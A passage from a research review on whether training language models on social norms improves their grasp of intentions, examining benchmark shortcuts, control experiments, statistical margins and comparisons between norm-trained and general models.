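Broken questions can create a false gain, but they can also hide a real one, because a model that understands the scene may lose points for a sensible answer. After the auditors removed the broken questions, HumanOmniV2's overall score rose from 68.9% to 71.8%. It fell to 66.9% when they also removed the questions that all four text-only models had answered correctly. The remaining 1,899 questions make up the hard version of IntentBench-Prime. This version is defined by a list of questions to exclude, so researchers who kept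 their results for each question can recalculate their scores without running their models again.

Even the hard version still has shortcuts. Qwen2.5-Omni, the model HumanOmniV2 was built from, scored 46.9% on it when given only the questions and options, compared with about 28% for guessing. The filter was deliberately strict and removed a question only if all four models answered it correctly.

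### What training on the test teaches

De Vries and colleagues also trained three copies of Qwen2.5-Omni on questions from the same sources as IntentBench. One copy saw only the questions and options. Another also saw a written caption of each video, by a captioning model that did not know the questions. The third saw and heard the video itself. The table gives their scores on the hard version of IntentBench-Prime, as percentages:

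| What the model received | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and options only | 46.9 | 62.0 |
| Questions, options and caption | 62.1 | 68.6 |
| Questions, options, video and sound | 63.2 | 69.5 |

Training raised the score of the copy without access to the scene by 15.1 points to 62.0%, more than twice the gain of the others. This copy could learn only what such questions and answers are usually like. Some of that is harmless, such as the format of the answer, and some may be general knowledge about people. But the trained video model scored 69.5%, so only 7.5 points of its score clearly depend on the video.

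Scores with captions were almost as high as scores with videos. The difference of 0.9 points is about 17 questions, too few to show that either is better. A general description may therefore be enough to give a video test to a text model such as Delphi. However, after training, scores with captions were only 6.6 points higher than scores with the questions alone, which leaves little room to detect a benefit from norms.

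The questions about emotions, which the auditors left unchanged, look even more doubtful. Each offers six words for what someone feels, and more than one can be right. In one example the right words are "nervous", "worry" and "surprised", and the wrong ones are "approval", "optimism" and "admiration". Yang and colleagues drew the wrong words at random from other groups of emotions, so the right words will often stand out as a related group. Training on the questions alone raised the score, which penalizes both missed words and wrong ones, from 37.7 to 75.8. With the video, the trained model reached 86.8.

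The questions about lying have a simpler flaw. The speaker is telling the truth in 120 of the 200 clips, so a model that always answers "truthful" would score 60%. The three trained copies scored 60.0%, 60.5% and 60.7%.

A further control is to train a second model on the same questions without the reasoning. Yang and colleagues designed HumanOmniV2 to avoid shortcuts by describing the scene before reasoning about the question. During training, another language model rewarded it for accurate descriptions and sound reasoning. It scored 69.33% on IntentBench, compared with 64.20% for Qwen2.5-Omni. De Vries and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Omni on the same questions to give only the letter of its answer, and it scored 70.6%. The extra training questions, rather than the reasoning, could therefore explain the whole improvement. Describing and reasoning about the scene also took nearly seven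 times as long per question.

### Control runs, and when to stop

The best protection against shortcuts is to change the scene so that the right answer changes too. *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with pairs of computer-generated videos in which someone makes the same request in different circumstances. In one pair, the user asks how to use the clear space in the middle of a table. In one video the user is painting and needs a place to work, while in the other visitors are looking at finished paintings and the user needs a place to display them. Models should answer in their own words, or stay silent if nobody wants their help. When the speaker addressed the assistant in one video and another person in the other, the five best models responded to both or to neither 71.1% of the time, so they got at least one video wrong in most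 of these pairs.

The same design works in a multiple-choice test. In the story about the wild mushrooms, the question could be whether the man wants to share a treat or make his neighbour ill. The two versions would differ only in whether he feeds the mushrooms to his own children or throws his own share away. A model that relies only on the question and options will choose the same answer both times, so it will score zero if it must get both versions right to earn a point.

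A tester should run the following controls on both the norm-trained copy and the plain one. If any result in the right-hand column appears, the tester should not claim that norm training improved how well the model understands intentions, at least until they have repaired the test or found another explanation.

| Control run | Result that should stop the claim |
|---|---|
| Always give the most common answer | The trained model does no better |
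| Train the strongest available model on the options alone | It scores clearly above chance |
| Train it on the questions and options, without the story | It scores nearly as well as with the story |
| Replace the right option with a right answer to another question, and show the question | The model picks the replacement far more often than chance |
| Test any repair with a model that did not help to choose or rewrite the questions | The repaired test is no harder for it without the story |
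| Read the questions, starting with those that most models get wrong | There are enough broken questions to account for the gain |
| Repeat the training several times from different random starting points | The gain is no larger than the differences between runs |
| Compare the gain from norm training with and without the story | The gain is as large without the story |
| Change the story so that the right answer changes | The model usually gives the same answer to both versions |

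## Measuring what norm training adds

The basic way to measure what norm training adds is to compare two copies of a model that differ only in that training. Comparing Delphi with GPT-3 would not isolate the effect of norm training, because the two also differ in size, pretraining text and many other respects.

Guo and colleagues made this comparison on DeSIQ, their repaired video test. They trained T5-small on *Social Chemistry 101*, ETHICS and *Moral Stories* to make T5-small-Delphi, then trained both this model and a plain copy of T5-small on DeSIQ. They sometimes call the norm-trained model "Delphi", but Delphi itself is about 180 times as large and was also trained on Social Bias Frames and UNICORN's commonsense questions. A result for T5-small-Delphi is therefore weak evidence about Delphi. It is the cleaner experiment in one respect, though, because neither copy of T5-small had been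 trained on Social IQa's questions about motives.

### Twelve comparisons on DeSIQ

The table shows how many percentage points T5-small-Delphi scored above or below plain T5-small. Both models always received the question and the answer options, and processed all their inputs together.

| Source of distractors | Options | Question only | Question and transcript | Question and video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
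| Other videos | two | +2.2 | +2.1 | −1.7 |
| Other videos | four | +10.5 | +3.7 | +0.6 |
| Same video | two | +0.3 | +2.3 | −0.9 |
| Same video | four | −1.9 | −13.5 | −1.6 |

T5-small-Delphi did better in seven comparisons and worse in five. On average it scored 2.9 points higher when the distractors came from other videos, 2.6 points lower when they came from the same video, and 0.2 points higher overall.

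Differences would appear even if the norms had no effect, because the 762 questions are only a sample of those that someone could ask. For two models that are each right about 70% of the time, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 762) ≈ 0.046,

or 4.6 points. Only +10.5 and −13.5 are larger than this, and they point in opposite directions.

The calculation treats the two runs as independent, which is only roughly right because both copies answered the same questions. The margin of error therefore depends on how often one copy was right and the other wrong. If that happened on a fifth of the questions, the margin would shrink to 3.2 points, and the 3.7-point gain would just exceed it. But the questions come from only 127 videos, with six questions each, and a copy that misreads a scene may get several wrong at once, which would widen the margin.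 Calculating the correct margin requires the result for each question, which published totals don't include.

A gap of 10 or 13 points is very unlikely to come from luck in the choice of questions, but it could come from luck in training. Parts of the model start from random values, and the training examples come in random order. A number called the seed fixes both, and Guo and colleagues used one seed, 42, for everything.

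Their other results suggest that luck in training mattered a great deal. When they ran the two models with each input processed separately, giving them the question and two options, T5-small-Delphi scored 10.4 points lower than plain T5-small with distractors from other videos (50.2% against 60.6%). With distractors from the same video, it scored 10.4 points higher (59.6% against 49.2%). In both cases one model had learned something while the other had stayed at chance, and which one learned was the reverse of what the joined runs would suggest. An older kind of network, trained on joined inputs that included the transcript, scored 13.2% and 11.5% on questions with two options. Guessing would score about 50%, so results this low point to a fault in the training or scoring.

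Even if the gain of 10.5 points is real, it has little to do with understanding a scene, because the models had only the question and four options. When they also had the transcript, the gain fell by 6.8 points to 3.7, and with the video it was 0.6. If training on norms helped at all here, it helped the models match answers to questions.

Norms were also hard to apply to the transcripts. Guo and colleagues could not get the original text for this version of the test, so they used numerical features that others had extracted from it. A model that had learned about rudeness from English sentences therefore had to recognise it from those features.

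Guo and colleagues read their results more favourably, concluding that commonsense knowledge can improve performance. They point out that T5-small-Delphi has the highest score in three of the table's four rows. But when several scores are noisy, the highest is often highest by chance. Guo and colleagues also mention the 13.5-point loss, but leave explaining it to future work.

The paper also describes a question that only T5-small-Delphi answered correctly. A woman is upset when she receives her score, and the model must choose whether she scored lower than she expected or is pretending to be upset to trick her opponent. The paper attributes the right answer to the norms. However, when two models disagree, each is likely to get some questions right that the other gets wrong. To support the claim, such questions would have to be more common for T5-small-Delphi and involve norms more often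 than the other questions do.

These twelve comparisons are compatible with a small benefit, a small harm, or no effect. They rule out a large and reliable benefit for a model of this size trained this way.

### When other training helps with Social IQa

A model of this size may also be the wrong one to test. *UNICORN on RAINBOW* reports more than 200 experiments, with 4,800 trained models, on whether learning one kind of everyday knowledge helps with another. None of the models were trained on norms, but the study shows what such a benefit usually looks like.

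The main tool is the cost-equivalent curve, which expresses a benefit as the number of training examples it saves. To draw one, researchers train a plain model and a model with extra training on more and more examples of a task, then compare how many examples each needs to reach the same accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, a model also trained on six other commonsense datasets needed about 5,000 examples to match a plain model trained on 10,000. A model whose extra training was on GLUE, a collection of general language exercises, needed more than 10,000, so the GLUE training hurt slightly.

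Such a curve could reconcile two results about norms. Delphi clearly beat UNICORN on new moral tasks when Jiang and colleagues gave each model 100 examples. T5-small-Delphi showed no clear advantage after training on DeSIQ, which has 5,328 training questions. With that many examples, a model without norm training may learn what it would have learned from the norms. In *UNICORN on RAINBOW*, training on several tasks at once helped when examples were scarce but sometimes hurt when they were plentiful. With all the data, it lowered accuracy on one of the six tasks from 77.0% to 72.1%. A tester who uses only one amount of training data could therefore conclude that norms help or that they don't, depending on the amount.

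The results for Social IQa are the most relevant to intentions. All of them come from T5-large.

| Extra training | When it took place | Accuracy on Social IQa (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.8 |
| GLUE | before Social IQa | 74.3 |
| SuperGLUE, a harder successor | before Social IQa | 74.6 |
| Five other commonsense question sets | before Social IQa | 75.5 |
| Five other commonsense question sets | together with Social IQa | 74.8 |
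| ATOMIC | together with Social IQa | 75.0 |
| ConceptNet, a collection of general facts | together with Social IQa | 74.3 |

Training on question-answering data gave the largest gain, 1.7 points. GLUE and SuperGLUE, which were not written to teach social understanding, gave gains of 0.5 and 0.8 points, so some of the 1.7 points may come from general practice at language tasks. They are imperfect controls, because T5's pretraining had already included both. ATOMIC did slightly better than the question sets, 75.0% against 74.8%, when the researchers trained on each together with Social IQa. The question sets' slightly higher score came from a different training arrangement.

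With 1,954 questions, the margin of error for the difference between two independent models' scores is about 2.7 points, larger than any difference in the table. The evidence for a real benefit is that scores rose on all six tasks, by 0.2 to 2.0 points, when models were first trained on the other question sets.

The study found that ATOMIC helped little outside Social IQa, which Sap and colleagues had built from ATOMIC, although its records of people's motives and reactions should help with other tests of everyday reasoning too. On four of the other five tasks, ATOMIC changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.5 points. On the fifth, WinoGrande, ATOMIC raised accuracy by 1.2 points, but ConceptNet lowered it by 0.7. The researchers suspect that the change in format limited the benefit, because the model learned to complete entries in a list of facts and then had to choose between answers to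 a question.

Norm Bank has a similar problem because it trains a model to judge acts, while a test of intentions requires it to choose between explanations. If norm training doesn't help, the norms may be irrelevant, or the model may be unable to use them in the new format. A builder could find out which by rewriting some of the norms as multiple-choice questions.

Larger models gained more from extra training. On CommonsenseQA, it reduced the number of examples needed by more for T5-large than for the smaller versions, and T5-small did not always benefit on the study's tasks. The researchers gave every size the same number of training steps, which may have put the small models at a disadvantage, since they learn more slowly. Still, an effect of norm training would be hardest to find in T5-small. Anyone repeating the experiment should use at least T5-large, and preferably two sizes.

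### Training directly on theory of mind

Norm training is an indirect way to teach a model about intentions. Other researchers have trained models directly on questions about what characters believe, want and will do, then tested whether the models improved on different kinds of questions. If direct training doesn't carry over to those questions, there is less reason to expect that norm training will.

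Most of this research uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program rewards those that are correct, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Researchers usually compare this with fine-tuning on the correct answers, which is how Delphi and T5-small-Delphi learned their norms.

In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found large gains from training Qwen2.5 models on 3,200 questions about nested beliefs. The training questions went up to what one person thinks a second thinks a third believes, and the test questions added one more person to the chain. Reinforcement learning raised the test score of a model with 7 billion parameters from 28.8% to 82.8%, while GPT-4o scored 46.2%. On ToMi, a set of stories not in the training data, the same model rose from 54.7%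 to 74.0%. Using fine-tuning instead produced higher scores, 94.0% on the first test and 80.9% on ToMi.

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters almost doubled its score on one test while its written reasoning became 88% shorter. A model with half a billion parameters scored 85.8% on the questions with the longest chains. The researchers concluded that models may solve these tests without tracking anyone's beliefs.

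Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, found no such transfer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on every combination of three sets of questions and tested each version on a held-out fourth set, OpenToM. The seven trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, and the untrained model scored 59.2%. With 600 questions, these differences are within the margin of error.

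The models also learned very narrow skills. After training on two-option questions about a set of conversations, one version improved from 27.0% to 91.5% on new questions of that kind. But its score fell from 43.0% to 40.9% when it was asked to list which characters in such conversations knew something. Another version did better on longer chains of beliefs, rising from 73.3% with one person to 94.2% with four. The untrained model did much worse with four people than with one, as expected. Sarangi and Salam infer that the trained model had learned a pattern in how a program generated the stories.

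In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that the answer in Hi-ToM, the set with the long chains, is nearly always where the object was when the first person in the chain left the room. Using this rule alone, without considering what the others believe, gets 95% of the questions right, and 99% of those with three or four people.

They looked for such rules in eight sets of questions and found them in four. Those four include every test on which Lu and colleagues saw gains, but not OpenToM, on which Sarangi and Salam saw no gains. This probably explains most of the disagreement between the two studies.

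Zhong and colleagues then measured transfer from both kinds of training data, averaging three runs with different seeds. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on datasets it had not trained on.

| Trained on | Tested on | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM (has shortcuts) | Hi-ToM | 43.6 | 34.2 | 35.3 |
| OpenToM (none found) | ToMATO | 67.5 | 56.8 | 70.4 |
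| OpenToM (none found) | ExploreToM | 62.0 | 63.5 | 71.0 |

Training on data with shortcuts made the model worse at a new test, regardless of the training method. Training on cleaner data helped, but only with reinforcement learning and written reasoning. The 9-point gain on ExploreToM is hard to interpret because that set has shortcuts. The gain was 2.9 points on ToMATO, a set of conversations in which no shortcuts were found. The ToMATO result is the most convincing evidence here, though modest, that training on theory of mind can carry over.

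Fine-tuning on OpenToM lowered the model's ToMATO score by 10.7 points. Norm training could have a similar effect, because it has relied on fine-tuning so far. A model that learns to reproduce answers may become worse at tasks that need the same knowledge in another form.

Zhong and colleagues also changed a word or two in stories so that the right answer changed, for example by replacing "like" with "dislike". On the altered OpenToM stories, the fine-tuned model's score fell from 83.1% to 66.0%, and the reinforcement-learning model's score fell from 89.1% to 81.2%. They found questions about intentions less prone to shortcuts than questions about beliefs, which a model can often answer by tracking who was in the room. This is encouraging for testing norm training on questions about motives.

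### Copying rules and using them

Models often work out what a character believes but then fail to use it, as GPT-5 did with Mary and the mouldy crisps. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva et al., 2026) trains models to write a short rule linking the character's belief to their action before answering. In one story, a colleague swaps the oat milk in Noor's jug for almond milk while she is busy. A suitable rule is that if Noor believes the jug contains oat milk, she will use it for the latte.

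A norm has much the same form: if someone is in a certain situation, people expect them to act in a certain way. The results therefore hint at how best to teach norms. The table shows average accuracy across five sizes of Qwen2.5 and four tests.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| None, but with an instruction to write a rule first | 52.4 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 66.7 |
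| Fine-tuning on rules and answers | 61.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with free reasoning | 67.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with rules | 74.2 |

Models did best when they wrote their own rules and were rewarded for correct answers. Models trained to copy good rules did worse than models trained only on the answers. Training on Norm Bank resembles the copying condition, because the model learns to reproduce verdicts without having to use them. Developers might get better results by rewarding a model for correctly inferring why someone broke a norm.

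This result is limited because each model was trained and tested on the same four collections, and Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts in two of them. The reward also did not check whether a rule was true or whether the model had used it. More generally, *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) suggests that models trained to reason in this way may become more reliable at applying abilities they already had, without gaining new ways to reason about minds.

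### ZenGen

*ZenGen* (2026) describes the most ambitious recent attempt to train social intelligence. The ZenGen models are Qwen models of four sizes, trained further in two stages. Stage 1 teaches them to track beliefs, desires, intentions and knowledge. Stage 2 adds emotions, negotiation, deception, social roles and norms. In both stages, the models first imitate reasoning written by stronger models and then train with reinforcement learning.

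After both stages, the models' average score on five tests was between 4.3 and 7.8 points higher than that of the models they started from. This is a clear improvement, but the norms were only one ingredient, and no copy went through the same training without them. The nearest thing to a test of the norms is the change between Stage 1 and Stage 2, shown here in percentage points for models with 8 to 32 billion parameters:

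| Test | 8 billion | 14 billion | 27 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM (nested beliefs) | −1.0 | 0.0 | −0.9 | +2.0 |
| FANToM (beliefs in conversations) | +1.6 | −0.9 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| ToMBench (mixed theory of mind) | +1.4 | −0.9 | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| EmoBench (emotions) | +12.5 | +9.6 | +4.0 | +3.6 |
| SoMBench (beliefs, dealings with others, norms) | +5.1 | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.4 |

Theory-of-mind scores hardly changed in Stage 2, though they should have risen if learning about norms and roles made models better at inferring mental states in general. Almost all of the gain is on emotions, which Stage 2 taught directly. This evidence is only suggestive, since Stage 2 might have helped with motives in ways that these tests don't measure, and two of the theory-of-mind tests can be passed using shortcuts. But it doesn't support the idea that learning norms helps models understand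 intentions.

SoMBench, which the same team built, may be more useful to a tester than the models. It has 3,481 questions about 284 scenarios, written in Chinese, and two students with a background in psychology checked each one. Every question has a label for the ability it tests, so a tester can see whether norm training raises scores on motives or only on norms. Twenty models averaged 42.4% on inferring deeper motives and 52.3% on recognising social norms. The team rewrote about half the questions to make them harder, and kept many because models got them wrong, so neither average measures how well models do in ordinary situations.

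The form of the question strongly affects scores. The 20 models averaged 94.5% when they had to pick one right answer and 55.6% when they had to pick all the right answers. A norm-trained copy that only got better at choosing several options would seem more socially intelligent, so a tester should compare scores on each form separately. Some of the training cases in *ZenGen* also use the formats of existing tests, though not their questions, and familiarity with those formats could account for part of the improvement.

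### Controls that are still missing

A better score after norm training shows that the training helped, but not that the norms did. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, showed how misleading the simple comparison can be. They studied systems that look up facts about the names in a sentence and feed them to a language model along with the text. The usual evidence for such systems is that they beat the same model without the facts. Fu and colleagues replaced the relevant facts with facts picked at random, and then with random numbers, and averaged five runs of each. These are the scores of two of the systems, on a scale where 100 is perfect:

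| What the model received | K-BERT, finding medical terms | ERNIE, classifying names |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 92.5 | 73.6 |
| Text and relevant facts | 94.0 | 75.3 |
| Text and random facts | 93.9 | 75.4 |
| Text and random numbers | 93.8 | 75.1 |

The top two rows show a gain of 1.5 to 1.8 points from adding the facts, but the other rows show that almost any extra material would have produced a similar gain. Fu and colleagues think the extra material acts as random variation, which keeps a model from relying too closely on the exact training examples. However, when they replaced the large collections of facts with a smaller and simpler one, relevant facts helped more than random ones.

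These systems are older than most of the models in this field, and they receive facts with each sentence, whereas norm training happens beforehand. The same mistake is still possible. T5-small-Delphi had seen far more short English sentences about everyday life than plain T5-small before it started on DeSIQ, and any benefit might have come from those sentences, whatever judgements went with them. A full experiment would compare the norm-trained copy with several others:

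| Copy | Training before the test | What a lead over this copy would show |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | none | the extra training helps, for whatever reason |
| Neutral text | an equal amount of ordinary text, without judgements of conduct | the norms do more than further practice with language |
| Situations only | the same acts and situations without verdicts, with missing words to fill in | the verdicts add something to the descriptions of everyday life |
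| Scrambled norms | the same acts, with the verdicts shuffled among them | it matters that the verdicts are true |

After scrambling, driving a friend to the airport might be labeled "irresponsible" and stealing a car "good". Each verdict should appear as often as before, so that the two copies are trained on the same words equally often. Norm Bank repeats most acts in two to six forms, and all the forms of an act should get the same false verdict. Otherwise the scrambled data would be inconsistent in a way that the real data are not. Reversing every verdict would be a poor control, because a model could still learn which acts people care about and be wrong only about which are good and which are bad.

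Training on scrambled norms can also lower a model's score. Suppose the norm-trained copy and the plain copy both score 70%, while the scrambled copy scores 66%. The norm-trained copy leads the scrambled copy by four points because the false norms lowered the scrambled copy's score, not because the true norms helped. A tester therefore needs to compare the norm-trained copy with both the scrambled copy and the plain one.

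The same approach can test any other explanation for a gain. Oh and colleagues noticed that models that wrote rules also wrote less, so brevity might have caused the improvement. To check, they trained other models to reason freely but briefly. On Hi-ToM, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 44.4% with long reasoning, 46.1% with short reasoning and 60.0% with rules, so brevity explains little of the difference.

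They also repeated their main comparison with three seeds, and could report that rules were worth between 6.2 and 8.4 points more than free reasoning. Three runs are enough for an effect that large. The effects in the DeSIQ table are mostly under 3 points, and runs can differ by more than that. In one of the tasks that Fu and colleagues used, five runs of the same system with the same facts had a standard deviation of 3.6 points. If runs of a norm-trained and a plain copy have a standard deviation of 2 points, the margin of error with five runs of each is

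2.31 × 2 × √(2/5) ≈ 2.9 points,

where 2.31 is the multiplier that statisticians use for so few runs. Ten runs of each would bring the margin down to 1.9 points. The tester should repeat the norm training as well as the training on the test, because a single norm-trained copy may itself be unusually good or bad.

Repeating all twelve comparisons with five seeds is practical for a model as small as T5-small. Guo and colleagues report that each training run took two to three hours on one GPU, so the 120 runs needed would take 10 to 15 days on the same machine.

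More runs can't make up for too few questions. Detecting a 2-point difference between models that are each about 70% accurate takes roughly 4,000 questions if their errors are unrelated, and about 1,900 if exactly one model is right on a fifth of the questions. DeSIQ's 762 questions and the roughly 230 questions about motives in Social IQa's development set are both well short of either figure.

Finally, the tester should give every copy an unrelated test, such as school mathematics. Lu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not harm their models' performance in mathematics, but fine-tuning on theory-of-mind answers reduced it to nearly zero. Training on more than a million short verdicts could do similar damage. Norm training might then teach a model something useful about motives and still lower its score on the intention test, because the model had lost other abilities the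 test requires.

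## Comparing norm-trained models with general large models

There is little reason to train a model on norms if a general large model does as well without it, and researchers disagree about whether one does. Jiang and colleagues argue that size and "general alignment alone" do not let a model fully predict people's moral judgements, so developers must teach it norms explicitly. Alignment here means further training that makes a model's answers more helpful and acceptable to people. Strimling and colleagues conclude that general models have already learned everyday norms from text, and predict them better than almost any individual can.

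The two groups used different tests and models, and Delphi had far more training on the kind of questions in its test than the general models it beat. These differences explain much of the disagreement.

### How much of Delphi's lead is label format?

Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on about 1.4 million Norm Bank items, then compared it with three general models on Norm Bank items that were not in its training data.

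| Model | Solved examples in the prompt | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | none | 92.8 |
| GPT-3 | none | 60.2 |
| GPT-3 | 3 | 75.2 |
| GPT-3 | 30 | 82.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | none | 79.4 |
| GPT-4 | none | 79.5 |

The widest gap, between 92.8% and 60.2%, is between two different measures. Delphi's 92.8% is the share of its written answers that human raters found plausible. For GPT-3's run without examples, Jiang and colleagues added a description of each class to the act and took the class whose sentence GPT-3 predicted best, so GPT-3 wrote no answers. The 60.2% averages how often that class matched the recorded one on free-form items (52.3%, with positive and discretionary counted as one class) and on yes/no items (68.1%). Always choosing the most common class would average 58.1%.

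This method therefore elicited almost no knowledge of norms from GPT-3, but the model may have had more than the method revealed. When GPT-3 was given three solved examples, raters accepted 75.2% of its written answers. Three examples can teach very little about right and wrong, so they probably helped mainly by showing GPT-3 what kind of answer to give.

The next table compares Delphi with GPT-3 at its best, with 30 examples, under each way of scoring the answers.

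| Type of item | What counts as correct | Delphi | GPT-3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | the right one of three classes | 80.4 | 49.9 | 30.5 |
| Free-form | the right one of two classes | 93.5 | 68.9 | 24.6 |
| Free-form | wording as favourable or unfavourable as the recorded answer | 94.6 | 78.8 | 15.8 |
| Free-form | raters find the wording plausible | 91.2 | 83.9 | 7.3 |
| Yes/no | the right class | 98.0 | 82.2 | 15.8 |
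| Yes/no | wording that matches the recorded answer | 98.1 | 82.9 | 15.2 |
| Yes/no | raters find the wording plausible | 94.3 | 81.6 | 12.7 |

On free-form items, the gap between Delphi and GPT-3 shrinks by about three-quarters when people judge the wording of the answers, rather than a program matching their classes. The raters accepted more of GPT-3's answers than the program did, and fewer of Delphi's. Some of GPT-3's apparent mistakes were therefore probably sensible verdicts that differed from the recorded one. The raters may also have been lenient, since "it's okay" is a plausible answer for many acts.

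Delphi leads GPT-3 by 12.7 points on yes/no items, and the scoring hardly affects this gap because agreeing or disagreeing with a statement is a simple format. Delphi may lead because it knows more norms. It also trained on nearly 400,000 yes/no items, and may have learned to recognise the ones with reversed verdicts. Some of GPT-3's errors were certainly about norms rather than format; for example, it called skipping work when you are sick "not good".

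GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored almost the same, although GPT-4 was a much stronger model in general. If they had failed for lack of knowledge, GPT-4 should have done better. A more likely reason is that neither had seen examples of where Norm Bank's annotators draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable. The much smaller T5-large reached 86.9% after training on about 1,400 items, so learning that line takes few examples. The comparison still lacks a test of GPT-4 with a similar number of examples.

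Delphi's lead shows that training on social norms is a good way to reproduce the judgements of a particular group of annotators, but it is much weaker evidence that general models do not understand norms.

### Why two small models beat GPT-3 on DeSIQ

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, nearly 3,000 times as many as T5-small. But when Guo and colleagues tested it on DeSIQ, their repaired video test, it scored lower than both plain T5-small and the norm-trained T5-small-Delphi. The table gives accuracy with two answer options, where guessing scores 50%. The small models' scores come from the runs that joined all the inputs.

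| Distractors | Input besides the options | GPT-3 | T5-small | T5-small-Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other videos | question | 54.8 | 73.5 | 75.7 |
| Other videos | question and transcript | 59.8 | 74.7 | 76.8 |
| Same video | question | 54.4 | 63.1 | 63.4 |
| Same video | question and transcript | 60.1 | 65.4 | 67.7 |

Plain T5-small had no norm training, yet its lead over GPT-3 is 70% to 96% as large as T5-small-Delphi's. Both small models were trained on 5,328 DeSIQ questions and GPT-3 was not, so that training, rather than norm training, is the most likely reason they outscored it.

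Guo and colleagues also gave GPT-3 the three most similar training questions, with answers, before each test question. Its scores fell slightly, to 54.1% and 53.3%. A model can learn much less from three examples than from thousands, particularly if the thousands show a general pattern in how right answers fit questions.

The small models' advantage also depended on their design. When Guo and colleagues had them process each input separately, GPT-3, without any training, outperformed them in six of the eight possible comparisons. Training on norms can't explain this reversal, because T5-small-Delphi had learned the same norms in both designs.

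The comparison on DeSIQ-2.0, the newer version with four options, is even less informative about norms, because Guo and colleagues report no result for T5-small-Delphi on it. They compared plain T5-small with ChatGPT:

| Input besides the options | ChatGPT, untrained | T5-small, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 59.6 | 57.2 |
| Question and transcript | 59.2 | 52.0 |
| Question and video | – | 68.9 |
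| Question and sound | – | 74.1 |

ChatGPT scored higher than T5-small in both comparisons where the models had the same inputs, though its 2.4-point lead when given only the question is within the margin of error. T5-small scored higher only when it could use pictures or sound, which ChatGPT did not receive. The paper states that its best model beat ChatGPT by 24.52 points, but the scores in its tables, 74.13% and 59.61%, differ by 14.52 points.

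General models soon surpassed that result too. Video-LLaVA scored 85.69% in 2024. Shortcuts may explain much of that score, but it still shows that GPT-3's low score in 2023 was a poor predictor of how general models would perform a year later.

### What general models know about everyday norms

The best evidence that general models know social norms comes from Strimling and colleagues, who tested four models on 555 combinations of a behaviour and a place. None of the models had special training on norms for the task. The average error in the table is the average distance between a model's rating and the participants' average rating, on the scale from 0 to 9.

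| Model | Average error | People it beat, with decimals allowed | People it beat, with whole numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The participants could give only whole numbers, so the last column is the fairer comparison. GPT-4.5 still did better than 553 of the 555 people when its estimates were rounded.

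However, the models estimated the average rating, while the participants gave their own. Suppose a woman doesn't mind phone calls on a bus but knows that most people do. Her rating will be far from the average, even though she could have predicted the average exactly.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Each average rests on about 40 ratings and has a typical standard error of 0.32. The ratings for a typical scenario therefore have a standard deviation of about

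0.32 × √40 ≈ 2.0.

If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a person's own view typically lies 0.8 × 2.0 ≈ 1.6 points from the average. Someone who knew every average perfectly but disagreed with it as much as people usually do would have about twice the error of any of the models. Strimling and colleagues also asked each model five times and averaged its answers, which reduces the random variation that remains in a single human rating.

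Strimling and colleagues reply that when people call something inappropriate, they are largely reporting what they think their society expects, not just their own preference, so they too are estimating a shared standard. This is reasonable, but the tasks still differ because people can know the shared standard and reject it. The simplest solution is to ask people to predict the average rating as well, which the researchers suggest for future studies.

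Even without the comparison to people, the results support the claim that general models know these norms. The models' estimates accounted for 82% to 91% of the variation in the average ratings, so they were very good at telling more acceptable behaviour from less acceptable behaviour. GPT-5 did best on this measure, even though its average error was larger than GPT-4.5's. It ranked the scenarios better than GPT-4.5 but placed them slightly less accurately on the scale.

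Strimling and colleagues attribute this knowledge to learning from text alone. That may overstate the role of text, because developers also train chat models on people's preferences between answers, which could teach the models something about what people find acceptable. Either way, a builder who can use such a model already has most of the knowledge of ordinary American behaviour that Norm Bank would provide.

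### The mistakes that general models share

The models do make some large errors. These are the average human ratings and the models' estimates for six of the ten scenarios that GPT-4.5 got most wrong.

| Scenario | People | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.6 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
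| Drinking water at a job interview | 5.4 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| Reading in church | 6.4 | 2.7 | 8.1 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Reading in class | 7.9 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.7 | 3.0 | 8.9 | 7.9 | 8.4 |

All four models were too strict about mumbling at the movies and too lenient about kissing there. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models relied on the bad reputation of mumbling in general, while people realised that it is the least disturbing way to talk in a cinema. They think films and novels, in which couples often kiss at the movies, may have led the models to rate kissing there as more acceptable than people do.

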